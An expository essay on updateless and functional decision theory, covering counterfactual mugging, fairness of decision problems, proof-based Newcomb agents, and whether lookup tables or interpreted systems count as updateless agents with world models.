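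Unlike Son of X, such an agent doesn't need an earlier chance to commit. It could pay even if it had always known that the coin landed tails, as long as it thought it likely enough that there was another world where it had always known that the coin landed heads. If it thought there was only a 2% chance that such a world existed, it would pay only if *c* were above 0.5. An ordinary follower of CDT wouldn't pay even if it cared about other worlds, because nothing it does in one world causes anything in another.

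Preferences like these can have unwelcome effects in an agent that is meant to learn what to value. In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski describes a UDT agent that is unsure whether eating meat is wrong. Suppose its prior gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and it then learns that eating meat is fine. By the values it has learned are correct, a meal of meat is worth 1. But the vegetarian values in its prior may be "nosy", meaning that they also apply to worlds where they are mistaken. If the same meal is worth −1.5 by those values, its total value, weighted by the prior, is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, and the agent refuses the meat.

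Demski thought the problem might be limited, because values that apply to more worlds may give less weight to each. If the vegetarian values had to split their weight equally between two worlds, the loss would fall to 0.75 and the agent would eat the meat. The commenter cousin_it found nosy preferences irrational and not worth modelling. He compared them to thanking Zeus for saying that cows have feelings, then concluding that eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had said they had none.

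The case for caring about other worlds is much weaker if they are impossible, as when Omega bets on the parity of a digit of π that the agent already knows. Stastny considers it nonsensical to have preferences about what happens in such a world, but suggests a way around this in some cases. There might be a real world in which Omega bet on the opposite parity, and the agent's decision to pay could be evidence of what happens there. This wouldn't help if a fixed process determined which way Omega bet, because Omega would then bet the same way everywhere.

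Another commenter on *Complete Class*, Diffractor, doesn't agree that such preferences are nonsense. Diffractor imagines looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good, and doesn't think it obviously irrational to hope that a cosmic ray flips a sign in the utility function of some agent there.

A reply to Stastny's post doesn't need such hopes because it treats the matter as a negotiation. An agent that knows the digit is even has no direct reason to deal with a counterpart that "knows" it is odd. But both could make an agreement with a version of the agent that hasn't calculated the digit, since that version considers both of them possible. The agent that knows the digit then cares about its impossible counterpart only because the ignorant version does. An agent that has always known the digit would need a further reason to honour an agreement with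 a version of itself that never existed.

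## When the environment responds to the reasoning as well as the choices

Omega pays anyone who would have handed over $100 after tails, whether they compared policies, kept an old promise, cared about other possible worlds or read the answer from a table. But another being might examine the agent's program and pay only agents that compare policies, so two agents that always make the same choices could earn different amounts.

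### Fair problems

A problem is *fair* if its payoffs depend on the agent's policy and not on how the agent computes it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say more informally that the outcome should depend only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Let *s* stand for everything else that affects the payoff in a fair problem, such as the result of a coin toss or a predictor's random errors. The payoff is then a function *u*(*s*, π), where π is the agent's policy.

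If two agents with the same policy face such a problem, both receive *u*(*s*, π) for every *s*, so their average payoffs are also equal. An agent's beliefs, motives and program aren't inputs to *u*, so they can affect the payoff only by changing the policy.

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) describes an agent that follows CDT but is so proud that it would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay. It refuses to pay, as a follower of FDT would, so a blackmailer who cares only about the agent's response has no reason to threaten either agent. Both keep the same amount of money. They may not value it equally, so the argument works only if payoffs are measured in money or some other common unit.

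Theories that update require a narrower class of problems, in which the policy doesn't affect which observation the agent receives and the payoff depends only on the response to that observation. Updating and policy selection agree when both conditions hold.

| Problem | Fair for a theory that updates | Fair for an updateless theory |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an umbrella | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Yes | Yes |
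| Counterfactual mugging | No | Yes |
| A fine for following UDT | No | No |

A follower of EDT can accept Newcomb's problem as fair but complain that Omega judges people after heads by what they would have done after tails. Followers of CDT may also object to Newcomb's problem. As Schwarz points out, they can say the winnings depend on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

The definition of "fair" can therefore favour one theory over another. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but Schwarz thinks this is true only if one defines fairness to suit FDT. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, finds the claim weak because Yudkowsky and Soares never define the class of fair problems. Defining it by policies makes the claim clearer but doesn't answer Schwarz. By definition, the policy with the highest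 expected utility in advance earns the most on average in these problems, but a follower of CDT can still deny that this is the right test.

The class also depends on what counts as a single problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair for a mind reader to give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because this rewards behaviour in a different problem. But a UDT agent can have one policy that covers meeting both the mind reader and Newcomb's predictor. If it expects to meet the mind reader more often, it does better by taking both boxes.

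Even in a fair problem, some agents may be unable to follow the best policy. Suppose Fiona, who follows FDT, must press a red or a green button, and the game pays $10 to anyone who presses a different button from a copy of Fiona. Any two players who press the same button get the same amount, so the game is fair by the definition above. But if Fiona's program is deterministic, her copy always presses the same button she does, and she never wins. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use a similar example, think it would be more reasonable to test a follower of CDT against a copy of itself than against a copy of Fiona. They don't know how to adapt problems to the agent being tested in general.

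### Payoffs that depend on the program

In the simplest unfair problem, a judge rewards or punishes agents for using a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares invent *alphabetical decision theory*, which tells an agent to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but it does well if a predictor rewards only the agents that use it and punishes all others, including any that choose the same actions for better reasons.

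Schwarz points out that an engineer who expected someone to punish agents for using FDT would be wise not to build an agent that uses it. A commenter on his post replied that this hardly counts against FDT, since a theory can change an agent's decisions but not the fact that the agent used that theory to make them. The two claims are compatible, because an engineer can have good reason not to build the agent that reasons best.

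An environment can also charge an agent for its reasoning. Suppose the agent pays a millionth of a cent for each policy it compares. The charge is negligible for the four policies in the umbrella problem, but comparing the 2⁶⁴ policies for six yes-or-no facts would cost about $184 billion. An agent that looked up the answers in a table would pay nothing, because it wouldn't compare any policies.

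This is unfair by the definition, but it is normal, because every real agent spends time and energy on its decisions. MacAskill says he is glad he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, because no brain could do their calculations at every moment. He expects the best procedure for a person or an AI to be a messy set of shortcuts that depends on the agent's surroundings and computing power. An argument about fair problems can't show that UDT would be the best program to run on an actual machine.

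A predictor can read an agent's source code and still be fair. If it reads the code only to work out what the agent will do, and does so equally well for every program, two programs with the same policy earn the same amount. But a predictor could respond to the text instead. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast episode, the host Daniel Filan describes a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if they found a certain string in the opponent's code and otherwise defected. An author could put the string in a comment, which doesn't affect what a program does, and get better treatment for the same behaviour. Filan thought checking for a string could still be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent.

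### When the agent can simulate its predictor

A predictor can unintentionally treat two programs differently if it can understand only one of them. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an hour to analyse the agent's program. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it can establish that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty.

| Program | Prediction | Winnings |
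|---|---|---|
| Returns "one box" at once | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Does a year of calculation, then returns "one box" | None | $0 |
| Returns "both boxes" at once | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Does a year of calculation, then returns "both boxes" | None | $1,000 |

The first two programs have the same policy, but if the predictor can't find a shortcut through the long calculation, one wins $1,000,000 and the other wins nothing. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* makes the same point, that a predictor who understands only sufficiently simple algorithms responds to more than the decision.

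A related problem is Gary Drescher's *agent simulates predictor*, the earlier case in which an agent can simulate its predictor and ends up with an empty box. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee that the agent will take both boxes because it has a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In each, the agent searches for a proof that one of its actions will earn $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. One of the two uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove Peano arithmetic is reliable, but searches only proofs up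 to some maximum length.

**The agent has the stronger axioms.** Using ZFC, the agent can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will, so it can also prove that taking one box earns $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a better result, so it takes one box. The agent's search is finite, so the predictor can verify the outcome step by step and fill the box.

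**The predictor has the stronger axioms.** The predictor's search is now the finite one, and the agent can verify the search's result step by step. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both earns $1,000. Either way, it takes both. The predictor can prove this quickly, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

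The second agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are reliable, so it can't prove that the prediction will match its choice. A commenter suggests that taking both boxes might then be right, but still finds it worrying that the agent can prove taking one box would earn nothing and can't prove it would earn $1,000,000.

A program that simply returned "one box" would have won $1,000,000 from the same predictor. An agent can get the same result by choosing a policy early in its reasoning, so that it settles on one box before it works out the prediction. UDT1.1 has no step that recommends this, because it compares mappings and assumes that how it computes the best one doesn't affect the payoff.

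Excluding such problems as unfair seems too convenient, because this predictor is not biased against any decision theory. It is merely limited, as every real predictor is. The problem also becomes fair if the predictor learns from a long series of past games, since it can then predict what the agent regularly does without understanding the agent's program.

### Programs that must give the same answer

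An updateless agent needs to know what else in the world changes with its choice. *Towards a New Decision Theory* distinguishes two kinds of effect. The *computational consequences* of an output are its effects on programs that call the agent's program S and use its output. The *logical consequences* also include effects on programs that never call S but use Dai's S′, a program written differently from S that always gives the same output.

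S′ doesn't have to match S completely. In one of Dai's examples, S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, and in another it agrees with S only on some inputs. Omega can ignore which banknotes the agent would use and what it would do on meeting a kitten, as long as it correctly predicts the response to "tails". The predictor with a one-hour limit matches S only if S is simple enough. If S calculates for a year, its output has no logical consequence for the prediction.

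Taken literally, the description of S′ covers too many programs. Suppose S happens to return "pay" for every input, and a program K has one instruction, which is to return "pay". K then always gives the same output as S. But if S had returned "refuse", we would still expect K to return "pay". The agent can know that S′ matches S before deciding what to do, but it has to work out its own answer before it can know that K does. The function *M* in Dai's formula has to represent this difference. The agent can't rely on a general test for matching, because no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output.

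### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares based FDT on this kind of dependence. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. If two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. For example, working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. If both are pink, that is only a coincidence, since buying a green one in Paris wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

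In a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically, a follower of FDT compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and cooperates. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also has every instance of the function change together when the agent considers a different output. In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision, so a follower of FDT gives cancer the same probability whether it smokes or not, and smokes if it enjoys smoking. A follower of EDT abstains, just as it avoids petting the kitten.

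In symbols, a follower of CDT with observation *x* picks the action *a* that maximises

E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*],

while a follower of FDT picks the one that maximises

E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

Here *V* is utility, *P* is the agent's probabilities and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The operation "do" sets a variable to a value and changes only what depends on it. CDT sets the physical action, whereas FDT sets the output of the decision function, so its graph must include logical as well as causal dependence. A follower of CDT updates on the observation *x*, but a follower of FDT uses *x* to identify which output it is choosing, much as a UDT1 agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but leave it aside because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

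Functional decision theory (FDT) has also been applied to groups. Suppose voting costs $1,000, and each of ten people wins $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that they all follow FDT, each reasons that the others will decide the same way, so they all vote. But no two people have the same brain or the same beliefs, so we need to know how similar their reasoning must be to count as the same function.

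### When two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no minus sign wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative. If it means the opposite, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a predictor runs also depends on how we interpret its symbols. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

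The calculators alone don't establish this, because one output can depend on another without matching it. If one display always shows the negative of the other, each determines the other however we read the sign. Likewise, S's choice would still affect an S′ that always returned the opposite answer.

MacAskill expects the same difficulty for any account of dependence, however, and has a stronger argument. On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if we can match its states to the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in how we match them, very many systems run very many algorithms. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to imagine that part of the economy changing along with the agent's choice of boxes. A defender of FDT could allow only simple ways of matching states, but would have to say how simple, and the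 theory's advice could depend on the answer.

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone is from. On the most natural reading, MacAskill says, a follower of FDT treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept that result. This is reasonable, since an English person who took one box would still find it empty. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

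He also imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change in the process would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking only one. But any theory that maximises expected utility can switch its advice this way, because a tiny change in a probability can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options.

A reply beneath MacAskill's essay says that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for several theories, and recommends UDT as the clearer example. For a single agent whose possible observations and moves form a known tree, UDT compares policies by their expected utility under the prior, without asking what would happen if a function had a different output. This avoids the problem once the tree is drawn, but whoever draws it must decide whether the prediction varies with the agent's policy, and MacAskill thinks that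 question may have no answer.

Others defend taking one box by saying that, for all you know, you are the predictor's simulation. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a post from June 2026, objects that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation because you know you are conscious. FDT doesn't need this defence, because an agent following it can be certain that it is the real agent and still believe that the predictor's model computes the same function as it does.

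### Supposing that a function had a different output

If a deterministic function returns "one box" for some input, it mathematically cannot return "both boxes" for the same input, but a follower of FDT must still consider what would happen if it did. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT needs a theory of such *counterpossibles* and that its proponents admit they have no satisfactory one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims, some of which must be false, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions about how predictions would change.

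Schwarz doubts that this is enough. Supposing that the function had returned something else leads to a contradiction, and in mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, including that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 and that it contains nothing. It is also unclear whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer in one problem can assume that FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. If it can't, FDT might recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in another problem.

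Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem". This is possible in the ordinary sense, since some agents do choose *A*. It also keeps the agent from taking responsibility for everyone who uses the same theory. His example of that danger is someone deciding whether to have children, who would be miserable with them and has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

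Suppose life without children is worth 10 to this person, life with them is worth 1, and never having existed is worth 0. A follower of CDT takes their existence for granted and has no children. A follower of FDT reasons that if FDT recommended having no children, their father would probably have had none. If the probability of this is *q*, recommending no children has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*), so whenever *q* is above 0.9, they have children and get 1 when they could have had 10.

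A commenter objected that if each generation were certain to choose as the last one did, the story would require an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be only probable and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, aims to achieve cooperation between copies without these impossible suppositions. Its agents are Bayesian learners that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Because such an agent is uncertain about its own program, it can treat its action as evidence of what other agents with similar programs will do. This can give it a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. But the agent still updates on what it observes, so this reasoning alone would not lead it to pay Omega after tails.

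## Which agents should be called updateless

An agent might hand Omega $100 because it compares policies, keeps a commitment, suspects it is in a simulation or reads its answer from a table. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny therefore separates being updateless from having a UDT-like policy. *Updatelessness* is the maxim of choosing the action you would have wanted to commit to before you learned what you now know, and UDT is a theory designed to satisfy that maxim. A policy is UDT-like in a given problem if it chooses the same actions as some updateless agent's policy, and an agent can have such a policy without being updateless.

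A footnote to the post suggests a different definition, under which your decision-making is UDT-like if you sometimes do something *only because* a version of you elsewhere, perhaps in a hypothetical universe, would endorse it. Someone who gives $100 to any stranger who asks would pay in counterfactual mugging, as an updateless agent would, so the main definition covers them. The footnote's definition excludes them because their reason for paying is generosity.

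### Four standards

Someone who calls an agent updateless might mean any of four things:

1. **Matching in one problem.** The agent chooses as some updateless agent would in a single problem.
2. **Matching across a class.** The agent chooses as a particular updateless agent would for every observation in a stated class of problems.
3. **Computing from the prior.** The agent arrives at its choice by comparing policies under its prior, without conditioning on its observation.
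4. **Re-selecting.** If someone changes the agent's prior or the payoffs it works with, the agent switches to the policy that is now best.

If an agent only has to match an updateless agent's choice in one problem to be called updateless, almost everyone qualifies. Even a person who refuses to pay Omega chooses as an updateless agent with a different prior would. Fixing the prior excludes that person, but not a stranger who pays out of generosity. It is better to require matching choices across a wider class of problems. For example, if Omega's prize is only $50, a UDT agent refuses to pay, while the generous stranger still pays. But the class has to include problems where updating and policy selection lead to different choices, or every competent updater will qualify too.

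An agent can also compute from its prior without re-selecting correctly, for instance if it compares policies the right way but makes arithmetic mistakes. Another agent might re-select correctly without comparing any policies itself, by asking a UDT1.1 agent what to do each time something changes.

### Five agents and four problems

The table applies these standards to five agents that care equally about money. In the first three versions of counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. In the fourth, Omega bets on the parity of a digit of π that the agent has always known, and asks for $100 because the agent lost the bet. A question mark means that people dispute the answer or that it depends on something the problem doesn't specify.

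| Agent | Omega predicts after the commitment | Omega predicts before the commitment | No chance to commit before "tails" | Known digit of π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1.1 | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays? |
| Son of CDT | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Son of EDT | Pays | Pays? | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updater who suspects a simulation | Pays? | Pays? | Pays? | Refuses? |
| Table copied from UDT1.1 | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays? |

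Only Son of CDT and Son of EDT make commitments, so the first three columns are the same problem for the other agents. Son of EDT has a question mark because committing may or may not be evidence of what Omega has already predicted. UDT1.1 pays in the last column only if it is logically updateless.

The updater in the fourth row follows CDT and pays if it thinks it is likely enough to be Omega's simulation. When the digit is known, it should refuse unless it thinks a simulator may have deceived it about the digit.

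An observer who sees only the first version can't tell the five paying agents apart. Son of CDT refuses if Omega predicts before the commitment. If the agent hears "tails" before it can commit, Son of EDT refuses too. Suppose instead that Omega runs no simulation and predicts from a questionnaire the agent filled in last year. An updater who knows this keeps the $100. UDT1.1 still pays if the answers make Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment for payers than for refusers.

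No such test separates the copied table from UDT1.1. If the prize is reduced to $50, the agent has to hear about the change, so the new offer is part of its observation. The table has a separate entry for that observation, "refuse", which was also copied from UDT1.1. The same is true of any other problem whose description reaches the agent as an observation, provided that someone has copied the entry. A missing entry would distinguish the table from UDT1.1, but only because the copy was incomplete.

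An engineer could tell UDT1.1 and the table apart only by changing something inside them. Suppose the engineer lowers UDT1.1's prior probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/200 without giving it any new information. UDT1.1 now refuses to pay. The table contains no prior to lower, and its entry is still "pay".

A larger table could pass even this test. Suppose it has one dial with 100 settings for the prior and another with 100 settings for the value of the prize, and someone copies in UDT1.1's answers for every combination. A table with 64 entries would grow to 640,000, which is still small for a computer. It would re-select correctly at every setting without ever comparing two policies. A table can reproduce re-selecting in this way for any finite list of changes. Of the four standards, only the requirement that the agent compute from its prior excludes every such table.

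### The case for looking only at choices

Someone deciding which agent to build may not care about excluding tables. In a fair problem, where payoffs depend only on the policy, the copied table earns the same as UDT1.1. It also answers faster and uses less energy, and an inspector can check its entries one by one. If two people agree on what an agent would do in every situation it could meet, whether they call it "updateless" seems to make no practical difference.

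Economists have a general version of this view. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe *behaviourism* as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing what people do. It remains influential through revealed preference theory, in which preferring tea to coffee just means consistently choosing tea over coffee. A behaviourist about decision theories could likewise say that being updateless is nothing more than choosing as UDT1.1 does.

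The table works well if the designer knows in advance which observations the agent will have and has the right prior. If the designer later finds that the coin is biased, they can correct one number in UDT1.1 but may have to replace many entries in the table. They also need something like UDT1.1 to work out the new ones. For many tasks, the full table would be too large to build.

A behaviourist could fairly reply that how an agent behaves after a correction is still behaviour. But this behaviour includes responses to changes in the agent's own machinery, and two agents with the same policy can differ in those responses. Someone who cares about those responses therefore cares about more than the policy.

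### The case for looking at the computation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument against judging a mind by its behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, each as a string. Whenever a judge types a message, the machine finds a string that begins with the whole conversation so far and types the reply that comes next in it.

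Such a machine could seem as intelligent as a person for the whole hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Any intelligence belonged to the programmers, who had worked out all the sensible replies beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge can choose from a million messages at each of ten turns, the machine's builders must already prepare for 10⁶⁰ sequences. Block accepted that the machine might be impossible in practice, but his argument was about what we mean by "intelligent", and a merely conceivable machine can show that good conversation isn't enough for intelligence. A critic might answer that our judgements about such a strange machine are unreliable.

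This objection is much weaker against the copied table, which has only 64 entries when there are six yes-or-no facts. "Updateless" is also a narrower word than "intelligent". UDT is a method of using a prior, and the table has no prior, so calling it updateless would be odd even for someone willing to call Block's machine intelligent.

Dietrich and List defend a related position for economics, called *mentalism*. They hold that beliefs and preferences are real phenomena that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain what physicists measure. A theory can be about beliefs even if an economist's only evidence for it is behaviour. Similarly, an observer might infer from an agent's payments that it compares policies, and be right or wrong about this. Dietrich and List do not think economists must explain choices by brain processes. A mentalist about UDT could likewise call a program updateless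 whatever its language or hardware, as long as it compares policies by a prior.

Classifying the five agents by the computational standard gives quite different results from classifying them by their choices. The updater pays in three columns, but it conditions on everything it observes, so it isn't updateless. Son of CDT refuses in three columns, but it may well be updateless from the day of its commitment, because it can store the beliefs it had that day and use them to compare policies, whatever it learns afterwards. Stastny accordingly refers to "Son of X versions of UDT". In a comment on Stastny's post, Wei Dai was similarly happy for people to call FDT a version of UDT, although he didn't endorse FDT himself.

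An awkward case for this standard is a UDT1.1 agent that has found its best mapping, now reads its answers from memory, and deletes its search code to save space. It may then be identical, bit for bit, to a table that someone copied by hand. If the label "updateless" depends on the agent's history, two identical programs can need different labels. If it depends on the present program, the agent stopped being updateless when it deleted code it wasn't using.

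The present program seems the better guide to whether an agent is updateless. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of correcting the prior needs to know whether the search code is still there, rather than who once ran it. The table in both copies can still be described as the result of an updateless calculation.

### The case for treating reasoning as an interpretation

On another view, there may be nothing more to how an agent reasons than how well a given description of it works. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict what a system will do from the laws that govern its parts.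 Biehl and Virgo summarize Dennett as saying that we should interpret something as an agent if the intentional stance improves our predictions.

Someone who has never seen the contents of the copied table could predict it very well by treating it as an agent that follows UDT1.1. They would work out which policy is best according to the prior and expect the table to follow it. Someone with a printout of the table could just read the entry. How the table seems to reason therefore depends on what the observer knows, which a mentalist would find unacceptable. But for Dennett, successful prediction also justifies attributing beliefs to people, whose behavior nobody can look up in a printout.

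In *Formalising the intentional stance*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a mathematical version of this idea, though they don't claim to capture everything Dennett meant. At each step, their system receives one of finitely many inputs and produces one of finitely many outputs. An imagined theorist knows the probability of every output after every possible sequence of inputs, and so has the complete policy, not just a record of what happened.

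The theorist then looks for an imaginary environment in which that policy would be optimal. The environment sends the system its inputs and also produces a success signal that the system can't see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success happens at least once. If the policy is optimal for some such environment, the theorist may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there. The environment needn't resemble the system's real one.

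Many different environments usually fit the same policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is the *only* optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. It is easy to show that every deterministic policy meets this condition. For any such policy, there is a possible environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible, so the policy is uniquely best there, even if it seems senseless. A theorist can therefore attribute beliefs and a goal to a thermostat, to someone who refuses Omega and to someone who pays and then burns another $1,000. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem", because it counts against the hope that some feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from everything else.

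They also show that the attributed beliefs can change by something very like Bayesian updating. The theorist conditions on the system's inputs and also on its not having succeeded yet, even though the system never finds out whether it has succeeded. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be red or blue inside. At the first step, a red machine produces success 80% of the time whatever the agent does, and a blue one never does. The agent learns nothing before the second step, when the left button works only on a red machine and the right button only on a blue one.

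An agent that plans to press left succeeds at least once with probability 0.5. One that plans to press right does so with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, so the best policy is to press right. A theorist who assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded gives the blue machine a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 5/6, which explains the choice. The assumption makes sense because a second success would add nothing, so the agent's next choice matters only if it has failed so far.

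McGregor and colleagues show that the theorist could also attribute beliefs that update on the real inputs alone. In the example, the theorist must then suppose the agent thinks that no success can follow an earlier one. The agent expects the right button to work with probability 0.5 and the left with probability 0.1, so it presses the right one. An updateless agent would press the same button without updating on anything, because 0.9 is greater than 0.5, so an observer can't tell from the press which calculation the agent made.

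A deterministic UDT1.1 agent with finitely many inputs and outputs at each step has the same policy as some agent that updates by Bayes's rule and pursues a goal. The environments this second agent considers possible respond only to what it does, not to what it would have done, so none of them contains Omega. Anyone who describes the UDT1.1 agent this way must therefore explain its payment after tails differently, for example by supposing that it likes handing over money. Ruling out that explanation requires already knowing something about what the agent wants.

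Limited memory makes the interpretation harder. A driver who continues with a fixed probability at each junction is mixing deterministic policies. With no limit on memory, such a mixture can never be uniquely best, because if it is optimal then so are the policies it mixes. But it can be uniquely best among drivers who can't remember the first junction. McGregor and colleagues find that, in their version of the absent-minded driver problem, nobody can attribute to this driver beliefs that update in the way just described. A theorist has to mention the driver's poor memory, a fact about the driver's machinery, to explain why the driver randomises.

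In another example, a machine must make a special opening move and then keep repeating whatever signal it last received. With *n* possible signals, a machine with *n* memory states could repeat all of them perfectly if it didn't need a state for the opening move. The best such machine for the whole task reserves one state for that move, so it repeats one signal badly from then on. After the opening move, its policy is no longer the best for the rest of the task. Like an agent that has committed itself, the machine carries out a plan that was best at the start, but it does so because it is short of memory, not because of a predictor.

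Biehl and Virgo narrow the choice of interpretations by looking inside the system. They match each internal state to a set of probabilities, and require every change of state to be a correct Bayesian update and every output to be optimal by those probabilities. In one of their examples, a machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, and the machine produces one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. If we read the number as the probability of a particular hidden fact, the machine updates correctly and acts optimally. This approach assumes that the observer knows how the system works physically, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption. It also doesn't allow for approximate updating.

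Even this would not expose a copied table that keeps a complete record of its observations. An interpreter could match each record to the probabilities it justifies, and those probabilities would update correctly by construction. If the interpreter may also choose the goal, they can choose one that rewards whatever the table does. Looking inside a system helps much more when the observer examines how it calculates its output than when they accept any consistent interpretation of its states.

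### What a policy reveals about beliefs

Other researchers get more definite results by fixing the goals and assuming that the agent is good at achieving them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is given goals and is sufficiently capable of achieving them, anyone with access to its policies can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

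The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action in a given state leads to some result with unknown probability *P*. The agent must try the action 20 times, and can aim to get the result either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent aims for more than *r* when *r* is small and at most *r* when *r* is large. If it switches at *r* = 7, *P* is probably about 0.35.

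A goal's *depth* is the number of steps, or subgoals, that the agent has to complete in order. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth up to *n* is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, the error in the estimate of *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For a fair coin and a perfect agent, a depth of 201 gives an error of at most 0.05. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, this bound rises to about 0.07.

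The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent chooses without randomising. Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

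Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step, by contrast, can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. For example, if one of two actions is always better for the immediate goal, the agent only needs to know which one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments they can't fully see. For randomising agents, *δ* has to be below 1/2, because otherwise an agent that always tossed a fair coin between the two goals could qualify without revealing anything. The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals concern the real states, so the agent has to act on the right probabilities even though it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points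 out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

McGregor and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result, that a policy fits many sets of beliefs, because they let the theorist choose the beliefs and the goal together and accept any pair that makes the policy optimal. Richens and colleagues specify the goals, assume that the agent achieves them nearly as well as possible in the real environment, and observe what it does when the goal changes. They contrast this with Leonard Savage's theorem, which fits probabilities and utilities to an agent's choices if those choices are consistent enough. One might fit beliefs in this way even to an agent that acts at random, so the fit would not show that the agent had learned anything.

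The method uses only the agent's policy, so it recovers exactly the same probabilities from a capable agent and from a copied table of that agent's answers. This limits what "contain" can mean here. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one.

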